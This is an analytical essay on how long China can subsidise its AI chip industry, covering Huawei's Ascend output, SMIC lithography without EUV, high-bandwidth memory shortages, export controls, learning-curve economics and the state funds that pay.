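# How Long Can a State Subsidise an AI Chip Industry That Costs More and Performs Worse?

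## What it means to sustain a subsidised industry

An industrial subsidy is government help that lets firms make something at home when the market alone would not keep them in business. The practice is old and growing again. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counted $108 billion in subsidies across fifteen industrial sectors in 2024, or 1.3% of the firms' sales (*Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition*, 2026). Some subsidised industries went on to lead the world. Others closed when the money stopped, and a few ran for decades on public money without ever covering their own costs.

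The electronics company Huawei designs China's most important AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. SMIC manufactures them, and CXMT supplies a growing share of the memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 delivers about half the performance of one that its American rival Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Huawei chip also costs more to make. Chinese taxpayers, state banks and chip buyers cover the difference. Whether they can continue depends on how much it costs them, who notices the cost, and what they expect in return.

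### How an AI chip gets made

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or Huawei first use specialised software to lay out a chip's transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. Most design firms own no factory because a new one costs on the order of $20 billion (Bown and Wang, 2024). They send their plans to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's best chips.

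The foundry uses light to print circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon (the wafer), layer after layer, and then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. How finely it can print depends on its process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as 7 nm and 3 nm, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Printing lines 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024).

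Yield is the share of dies that work. A lower yield raises the cost of each working die, because a wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work. Yield falls steeply as dies get larger. In the simplest model it is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. With an invented D of 0.3, about 14% of 665 mm² dies work, against about 30% of 400 mm² dies. Huawei reduced its die size by almost exactly this much between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

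A fast processor also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory maker stacks memory dies, and a packaging plant sets the stacks beside the processor on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Packaging also joins several processor dies into one chip, because a single die cannot be much larger than 850 mm². Software divides the work among many chips and keeps them busy. Nvidia's is called CUDA, and Huawei's younger equivalent is CANN. The speed of a finished model on identical hardware can vary more than tenfold depending on the software that runs it.

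American export controls affect several of these steps by restricting sales to China of foreign HBM and the most advanced printing machines. SMIC can still print fine patterns on older machines by exposing one layer several times, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. The controls therefore raise the cost of production, especially at the scale that leading AI models need, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also argues. They also help Huawei, because Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia chips have to buy from another supplier.

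### Forms of support, and who ends up paying

A grant is the simplest form of support. Tax relief is of little use to a firm with no profit to tax, as the OECD points out, so governments tend to help unprofitable firms with below-market loans from state banks or share purchases by state funds. Local authorities can add cheap land and electricity. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which lobbies for American chipmakers, lists both in its complaint about China.

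Nobody has a full total of state support for the chip industry. The OECD's current count covers grants, tax relief and below-market loans but leaves out state equity, a serious omission for chips. The OECD's earlier *Measuring distortions in international markets* estimated that 21 large chip firms received more than $50 billion in total support from 2014 to 2018. It also found that below-market loans and equity were particularly large in this industry, and that one jurisdiction accounted for most of them.

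Protection, by contrast, need not cost the treasury anything. A government can tax, cap or ban imports, or press companies to choose the domestic product. Asia Times reported in September 2025 that Beijing had decided to block Chinese companies from using Nvidia processors. Buyers in that position are captive demand, meaning they must buy the domestic product or are under strong pressure to do so.

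Suppose a domestic chip costs $15,000 to make and an equally good foreign one sells for $10,000. The government can pay the maker $5,000 a chip, and the cost appears in the budget. Or it can ban the foreign chip, and the buyer pays the extra $5,000. The country bears the extra cost either way, but under the ban some customers who would have bought at $10,000 buy nothing at $15,000. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) explains that economists have generally preferred subsidies to tariffs for this reason. A subsidy does need tax revenue, though, which a government may not have. With AI chips, the buyer's share of the cost can be hard to see because it takes the form of extra chips for the same job, a larger electricity bill, and engineers' time spent on software faults.

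### Surviving, keeping pace and catching up

Sustaining an industry that trails a leader can mean three different things. The industry may merely survive, keeping its factories running even if their products are outdated. It may stay a constant distance behind the leader, say four years, for as long as the support lasts. Or it may catch up, after which the support can stop.

If the leader doubles its chips' performance every two years, a follower four years behind has a quarter of the leader's performance. To stay at a quarter, the follower must also double every two years, with worse tools. If it needs three years per doubling instead, then after six years its chips will be four times better but the leader's will be eight times better, widening the gap from fourfold to eightfold. Its managers can truthfully report progress every year even though customers are right that its chips are falling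 further behind.

### The yearly bill

The subsidy burden is what an industry costs the country each year as a share of national income:

burden = [(domestic unit cost − world price) × units + fixed support] ÷ GDP

Unit cost here means the cost, before any subsidy, of doing the work of one foreign chip. A domestic chip that costs $7,500 but does half that work has a unit cost of $15,000. Fixed support is spending not included in unit cost, such as spending on research grants or idle plants.

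A hypothetical country with a GDP of $2 trillion makes a million AI chips a year at $15,000 each, while the world price is $10,000. It also spends $3 billion a year on research and half-empty factories. The total subsidy is $8 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, which a determined government can sustain for a long time. If demand grows tenfold while the cost gap per chip and the other spending stay the same, the subsidy rises to $53 billion, or 2.65% of GDP, which is more than many countries spend on defence. A state can therefore support a very inefficient industry for decades if the industry stays small, but an AI chip industry has to produce chips in large numbers to serve its purpose.

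The world price is less reliable than it looks. It includes the leader's profit, and a leader with few rivals can charge several times what its product costs to make, so a much less efficient follower could still break even. Export controls also make the price hypothetical if no Chinese buyer can legally get the best foreign chips. The formula then measures the cost of lacking access to them. Washington imposed part of that cost, so the whole figure can't be attributed to Beijing's policy.

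### Learning, and the test for an infant industry

The classic defence of such spending is the infant-industry argument, which Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List put forward in the early days of industrialisation. They argued that a new industry has high costs because it is new, and that if the government shelters it while its firms learn, its costs will fall until it can compete.

Chips fit this pattern well. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, followed seven generations of ordinary computer memory from 1974 to 1992 and found that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a relation economists call the learning curve. Goldberg and colleagues get about 22% from more recent data on foundries. Much of the fall comes from rising yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a product's life as much as 90% of output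 can be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10%. At a 20% learning rate, a follower whose costs are 50% above the leader's needs just under two doublings to match them, because 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.96. However, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the curve to engineers' deliberate work on yield, so high output without that work would bring little learning.

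Learning by itself does not justify public money, because a firm that keeps everything it learns could, in principle, borrow against its later profits. The case for subsidy rests on knowledge that spreads to other firms, since no investor wants to pay for what competitors learn. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns about a third as much from another firm's extra chip as from its own. But they also found that knowledge spread as easily between countries as within them, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep the benefit at home. Followers can gain from this, as long as the leaders' suppliers and customers still deal with them. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that developed without substantial foreign technology.

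Software provides a separate argument for subsidies, because a chip becomes more useful as more people write programs for it. Each Chinese lab that finds a fault in CANN helps the next lab without being paid for it. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) shows that subsidies in such a market can leave both competing countries better off if this network effect is strong and the two products are not close substitutes. The second condition looks doubtful here, since Huawei's and Nvidia's chips do much the same jobs.

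John Stuart Mill accepted the infant-industry argument on condition that protection is temporary and the industry can later survive without it. Charles Bastable added a second condition, that the later gains must exceed the total cost of the protection, and the two together are known as the Mill-Bastable test. The second condition is demanding. If a state spends $8 billion a year for ten years, then at a 5% discount rate the industry must afterwards yield about $5 billion a year more, indefinitely, than the country would have had by importing. If the support lasts twenty years, the required gain rises to about $13 billion a year. A government that fears a blockade can legitimately count the value of a secure supply among the gains, but it can easily choose a value that makes the subsidy pass the test.

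The evidence on whether protection brings an industry to maturity is mixed. Napoleon's blockade of British trade sheltered some parts of France much more than others, and the economist Réka Juhász used the difference as a natural experiment. Cotton spinning had been small and scattered, with its largest cluster in the south, but after the blockade its centre lay in the better-protected north (American Economic Association, 2017). So protection can establish an industry, but the growth of spinning doesn't show whether the later gains repaid the cost of protection, which was Bastable's question. More recently, Arias, Georgieva and colleagues (2026) found in *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific* that the export gains linked to domestic subsidies mostly faded within three years, and that competitiveness improved only in products where the country was already competitive, which by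 definition excludes infant industries. However, governments tend to support weaker industries, so some of this poor record probably reflects which industries they chose to subsidise.

### Why failing firms stay open

Mill's condition supposes that support ends, and the Hungarian economist János Kornai explained why it often doesn't. A firm ordinarily has to cover its spending from its earnings. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), Kornai called this constraint soft when another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess. The more likely a rescue seems, the softer the constraint, and the less the firm responds to prices or tries to cut waste. Kornai wrote about Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, but he saw a milder form of the problem in mixed economies. The American loans to carmakers in 2009 would be an example.

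Subsidies to an infant industry are hard to police because the industry loses money by design. In its third year, a firm that is learning and a firm that has stopped trying can show the same losses, and both will ask for more time. In Melitz's model, the right subsidy never exceeds the cost reduction still to come, and it falls to zero as learning ends. A ministry following that rule would need to know how much learning is left, and its best-informed source is the firm receiving the subsidy. Melitz sees some merit in import quotas for this reason. As the domestic product gets cheaper, buyers want fewer imports and a fixed quota stops limiting them, whereas a government has to decide to cut a tariff or subsidy.

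### A frontier that moves

Melitz's model holds the foreign producer's cost constant. In the chip industry that cost keeps falling, which raises the subsidy bill more than one might guess. In the invented example below, domestic output doubles every year and domestic cost falls by 20% with each doubling. The world price stays at $10,000 in one case and falls by 15% a year in the other.

| Year | Chips made (millions) | Domestic cost | Support if the world price stays at $10,000 | World price falling 15% a year | Support if it falls |
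|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $15,000 | $5.0bn | $10,000 | $5.0bn |
| 1 | 2 | $12,000 | $4.0bn | $8,500 | $7.0bn |
| 2 | 4 | $9,600 | none | $7,225 | $9.5bn |
| 3 | 8 | $7,680 | none | $6,141 | $12.3bn |
| 4 | 16 | $6,144 | none | $5,220 | $14.8bn |
| 5 | 32 | $4,915 | none | $4,437 | $15.3bn |
| 6 | 64 | $3,932 | none | $3,771 | $10.3bn |
| 7 | 128 | $3,146 | none | $3,206 | none |

The industry needs $9 billion in subsidies over two years if the frontier stands still, but about $74 billion over seven if it moves. In the second case, the yearly bill triples before it starts to fall, even though the gap per chip shrinks every year. In year five, a finance minister would see only rising costs and a promise that they will fall. If the world price fell by 20% a year, the domestic industry would never catch up. The example also assumes that buyers take 64 times as many chips in year six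 as in year zero. Slower sales would slow learning, and captive buyers can buy only as many chips as they can afford.

The cost of sustaining a subsidised chip industry depends a good deal on whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it mostly doesn't: the carry-over was marginally significant in two of their seven memory generations and absent in the last two. On that evidence, a follower must start learning again at every node, and may reach good yields just as the leader's customers move on. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. Goldberg and colleagues also find that learning passes between technologies within a single foundry. That is more encouraging for SMIC, though TSMC has been building the same kind of experience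 for longer and at far greater volume.

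## How far behind China's AI chips are in 2026

Huawei's Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes fewer of them. In its September 2026 study *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip also does nearly seven times as much arithmetic, so Nvidia's output will have about 25 times as much total computing power.

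Epoch AI converts chips of different speeds into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and a chip that performs half as many counts as half an H100. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 production comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. These figures use the chips' rated speeds, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their rated speeds in use than Nvidia's do.

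### From memory wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by counting memory, because it thinks Huawei runs out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before processors. If processors or packaging ran out first, output would be lower than this estimate. The calculation starts with the number of wafers that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, begins processing into HBM each month. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

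Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates, since a factory that reaches 30,000 wafers a month in December has made far fewer than 360,000 that year. It also allows five months for a wafer to go into a finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026. Together, the two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

Epoch AI then subtracts the memory lost to faults in stacking and packaging, and assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output. That share falls to 65% by 2028 because Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers want the same memory. A smaller maker, XMC, adds a tenth as much as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. Epoch AI divides the total by the memory in each chip. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has 96 GB, so the estimate for that year is about 240,000 chips.

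The other 1.26 million need memory from somewhere else:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

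The last column multiplies Epoch AI's unit counts by each chip's published speed. It totals about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own 880,000. Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, counts for more per unit than the newer 950s, partly because it has much larger processor dies. Many of those dies reportedly came from TSMC through a shell company.

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Its estimate of smuggled memory, inferred from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, is much less certain, and Epoch calls it highly speculative. By these estimates, about two-fifths of Huawei's computing output in 2026 depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stock that Huawei cannot legally refill.

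Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone, its output will stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The forecast leaves out Huawei's 950PR, although that chip's memory may well be Chinese. Counting it would raise Huawei's 2026 output from about 0.5% to about 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of that kind, but a severe enough memory shortage could change those plans.

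Huawei's share hardly moves even though CXMT's HBM production grows very quickly. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which makes the combined gap nearly 200 to one. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 to one, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 to one as Nvidia's processors improve, so the combined gap is still about 100 to one. By then, better processors would help Huawei more than extra memory would. Epoch AI also tried an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

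The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a similar estimate in December 2025. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* starts from reported chip production instead of memory. In its median case for 2026, Huawei produces a million chips and under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. Doubling Huawei's production raises that figure only to 4%. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on the companies' published roadmaps.

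### What a dollar buys

Cost per unit of useful work is the comparison that matters for a subsidy. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300. With 4-bit numbers, the B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations a second (13.5 PFLOPS) and the 950DT performs 2. Huawei had no official price for its chip, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000, half the B300's rough price of $40,000. A buyer would then get 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar from Nvidia. The B300 reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4, so at half the price the 950DT would match the B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar.

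Which of these figures matters depends on the job. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters takes up 100 GB at 4 bits per parameter. To write one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all 100 GB and do roughly two operations per parameter. The 950DT needs 25 milliseconds for the reading and 0.2 for the arithmetic, so its processor is idle nearly all the time. The B300 takes half as long, only because its memory is twice as fast.

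If a user sends the same model a 2,000-token prompt, the chip can process all the tokens in one pass through the parameters. Reading the parameters still takes 25 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 400. The B300 does that arithmetic in about 60 milliseconds, nearly seven times faster. Most real work falls between these extremes. A company that serves many users at once shares each pass through the parameters among them, which makes arithmetic matter more. Training needs fast arithmetic, fast memory and fast connections between chips.

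Huawei designed its 2026 chips for different tasks. The 950PR processes prompts, which slow memory hampers little, and the scarce high-bandwidth memory goes into the 950DT, which generates answers and trains models.

Prices have risen sharply since Epoch AI made its assumption. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000).

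| Chip and price | Arithmetic per $1,000 (4-bit TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, $40,000 | 338 | 200 |
| 950DT, $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 100 | 200 |
| 950DT, about $37,000 (September quote) | 54 | 107 |
| 950PR, about $12,000 (September price) | 168 | 134 |

At the quoted price, the 950DT provides about one-sixth as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300 and a little over half as much bandwidth per dollar. The 950PR does better than the 950DT on both measures, and offers about half the value for money of Nvidia's chip when processing prompts. But these are selling prices during a shortage, so they include whatever traders can charge for scarce memory. The prices Chinese buyers pay may be well above what the chips would cost to make with normal supplies.

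Huawei's position per dollar has probably worsened over time. In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the Ascend 910B and the H100 had offered equal arithmetic per dollar in 2022, because the Huawei chip had about a third of the performance at a third of the price. That comparison used 16-bit numbers, so it isn't exactly comparable with the 4-bit one. The same article found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on paper. A year later, Epoch AI expects the gap to widen, now that SMIC makes most of the new chips' processors and Nvidia has advanced two generations.

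### Printing fine lines without EUV

Much of each chip's weakness comes from lithography, the step that prints a chip's circuit patterns. Leading foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can draw narrow lines in a single exposure. Almost all EUV machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength about fourteen times longer.

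SMIC gets fine lines from coarse light by printing a coarse pattern and multiplying its lines. For the thin fins of silicon that form its transistors, it prints lines 128 nanometres apart. It coats the sides of each line with a film, then removes the line, leaving two thin walls. Repeating the process turns the two walls into four, 32 nanometres apart. SemiAnalysis worked this out by taking apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, according to Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). SMIC made the Kirin on N+3, its best process in mass production, which it also uses for the Ascend 950.

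SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process in the 7 nm family. That is an achievement without EUV. But the teardown also found slanted walls in the finest wiring, metal residue at the bottom of the trenches, and more wiring layers than N6 needs. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

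N+3 also looks better on density than on any other measure. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that the process lacks the speed and efficiency of modern ones, and Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, draws the same conclusion from the teardown. Huxiu reports that one of Apple's small low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design skill, so the comparison overstates the weakness of SMIC's process. Still, a less efficient chip raises a data centre's electricity bill for the same work.

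The extra steps also lower SMIC's yield, though reliable figures are scarce. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reports of yields below 50% at 7 nm, against 90% at TSMC. It added that industry sources thought SMIC's yields were worse than the Financial Times had estimated. If the two foundries' wafers cost the same, yields of 50% and 90% would make a working SMIC die 1.8 times as expensive as TSMC's. SMIC's wafers probably cost more, so the difference would be larger.

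Yield falls sharply as dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and a wafer would produce about 30 times as many good phone chips as good large AI dies. Yield would be around 35% at 400 mm², about the size of each processor die in the Ascend 950. Huawei's choice of small dies looks sensible on these numbers, but it also means less silicon in every chip.

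### The memory shortage

HBM is the hardest input for Huawei to get. In late 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's B300. This was sooner than many expected. Earlier in the year, industry insiders thought CXMT unlikely to mass-produce even the older HBM3 in 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. But CXMT's yields are low, and people familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Investor. The two Korean leaders, Samsung and SK Hynix, already make the next generation, HBM4.

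Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping memory under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. This casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. But even if Huawei made none of those chips, its 2026 output would fall by only about 14%, from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

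Memory prices have risen because many buyers are competing for a small supply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. The 950DT has four memory stacks, so at that price its memory alone would cost about $16,000. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory. One broker's quote is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rise in chip prices that Reuters found from other sources.

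The broker's price also makes large-scale smuggling much more expensive than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times its entire Chinese supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, and found that Huawei's output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. At the $15 per gigabyte Epoch AI used, that memory would cost over $40 billion. An HBM3E stack holds 24 or 36 GB, so the broker's price works out at $110 to $170 per gigabyte, and the same quantity would cost $300 billion or more.

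### Software that wastes part of the chip

Huawei's software, CANN, appeared more than a decade after Nvidia's CUDA. Developers complain of bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their programs to CANN. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

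On paper, the 910C has about 76% of the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek found in tests that it delivered about 60%. Software probably explains some but not all of the difference.

CANN has a good chance of improving, because Chinese labs now have to use it. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding customers kept finding its faults, and labs that are short of chips have good reason to do the same for Huawei. Huawei has released much of CANN's code, so developers can fix problems themselves, and it gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for the programming style that CUDA uses. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster of 950DTs, a $150 million project for foreign customers, started running in November 2026. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale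 cluster of the same chips. DeepSeek therefore still wants Huawei's chips, but its plan doesn't show that Huawei has solved the problem DeepSeek met with R2.

### How Huawei hopes to close the gap

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in a rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192. On paper, one SuperPoD does as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 17 Nvidia B300 racks.

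The two designs differ, however. Inside Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all 72 are busy. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, and data that travels further passes through shared links that may be congested. The design suits models that divide their work among many specialised parts, known as experts, because the chips mostly exchange very short messages. For other work it depends on software to keep heavy traffic local, which is a weak point of CANN. Huawei hasn't published figures that would show how well the network performs. It also can't make many of these systems. Even on generous assumptions, McGuire expects about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

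Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei also plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, from 2 PFLOPS in the 950 to 4 in the 960 and 8 in the 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process should improve density by only about 20%, so nearly all of the fourfold gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both approaches lose more chips to defects, and a package that fails also wastes its good dies and expensive memory.

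Huawei has recently brought its schedule forward. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin, to outperform Huawei's best, the Ascend 950, by about 17.5 to one on paper. But the first chip of the 960 series, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). If it reaches the 4 PFLOPS that Huawei announced for the series, the gap would be about nine to one. However, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. American rules bar both firms from selling that memory to China, so the number of 960DTs may depend on the grey market.

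Huawei is also making a longer-term bet on LogicFolding, which splits a processor across two layers of silicon bonded one on top of the other. This fits more transistors in the same footprint without finer printing, and signals travel a short way between layers instead of a long way across the chip. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and can either use 41% less power at the same performance or reach a 13% higher peak speed, but not both at once.

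Folding an AI chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. Both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, half of the folded phone chips would be good, but only about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies would be. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia's Feynman chips should have stacked processors on a much denser TSMC process in 2028. In Huawei's favour, Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines.

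Huawei may also design better memory than its suppliers can make. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice as many data pins per unit area as Samsung's and SK hynix's current products. Judging by the evidence from CXMT, manufacturing it in volume could take years.

### Export controls and the prospect of Chinese EUV

McGuire wrote his study to oppose the Trump administration's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The administration justified the decision partly by arguing that Huawei was becoming a serious rival, which would make the export controls pointless. McGuire argues that Huawei's low output shows the controls are working and should stay. The estimates support him on output, since lithography and HBM are two of Huawei's tightest constraints and Washington restricts both.

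McGuire's forecast ends in 2027, and some effects of the export controls will take longer to help Huawei. Huxiu notes that SMIC has licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, so knowledge of how to make advanced chips without EUV is spreading. Demand is also strong. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. Running near capacity gives SMIC the practice it needs to improve its yields.

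A working Chinese EUV machine would do the most to narrow the gap, because SMIC could then print in one exposure what now takes several steps. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, cites reports in *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) that Chinese engineers have partly built prototypes, but says these are far from reliable tools. It puts SMIC three to five years behind TSMC. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

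## Who pays for China's chip industry

If China has no advanced lithography machines of its own until the 2030s, the extra cost of its chips will continue for years. The finance ministry pays only part of that cost. State banks, city governments, insurers, phone companies and the firms that buy the chips also contribute, and much of what they pay never appears in a budget.

### State funds, banks and insurers

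The best-known funder is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies for the state. Its first phase, in 2014, had registered capital of 138.7 billion yuan, and its second, in 2019, had 204 billion, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online. Fortune (2024) put the third phase, which began in May 2024, at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), and noted that earlier efforts had produced some failures and corruption scandals. The three phases together equal about half a percent of China's 2025 GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan, and the fund spreads its spending over many years.

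The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in phase three, but most of the capital comes from elsewhere. MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024) reported that six state banks pledged 114 billion yuan, a third of the total. Companies owned by Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and two Guangdong cities hold another 27.6%, according to the brokerage CITIC Securities. If the fund invests badly, the banks and the local companies would earn less and pay smaller dividends to the governments that own them, so the loss would eventually reach public budgets without anyone having to vote on it.

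The Big Fund doesn't always lose money. SMIC (2025) disclosed that the fund owned 32% of SMNC, a Beijing chip manufacturer in which SMIC held 51%. In December 2025 SMIC agreed to buy out the Big Fund and the other minority owners, some of them investment vehicles of the Beijing city government, for 40.6 billion yuan in new SMIC shares. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the price was about 98% above book value. The deal closed in June 2026 and made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to Cao (2026).

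If the sellers divided the new shares in proportion to their stakes, the Big Fund swapped a holding with a book value of about 13 billion yuan for shares worth 26.5 billion at the agreed price. By mid-November those shares were worth about 40 billion, down from more than 60 billion in July. That is a good return on paper, but SMIC's share price depends heavily on government policy, since investors know that many Chinese customers have no other supplier. SMIC also paid in shares, not cash, so its other shareholders bore the cost through a smaller percentage stake in the company.

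Beijing is also drawing on household savings. China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced in July 2026 that it and a sister company would set up a 5 billion yuan ($737 million) fund for chip investments (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). That week the Communist Party's main theoretical journal ran three commentaries calling for "patient capital", investment that accepts more risk and slower returns. Life insurers need long-lived assets because they pay most claims decades after collecting the premiums. But an insurer that accepts a poor return to serve national strategy passes the cost to its policyholders and shareholders, who may not notice for twenty years.

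### Tax relief, cheap power and guaranteed buyers

The OECD finds that technology firms get a larger share of their state support through the tax system than heavy industry does. Under 2020 rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, a qualifying factory that makes chips at 28 nm or finer can pay no corporate income tax for ten years. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates in *Far From Normal* that direct grants across the Chinese economy grew about as fast as GDP over the past decade, while tax benefits grew faster. Only profitable firms benefit from the tax holiday, so it will matter more now that SMIC makes money.

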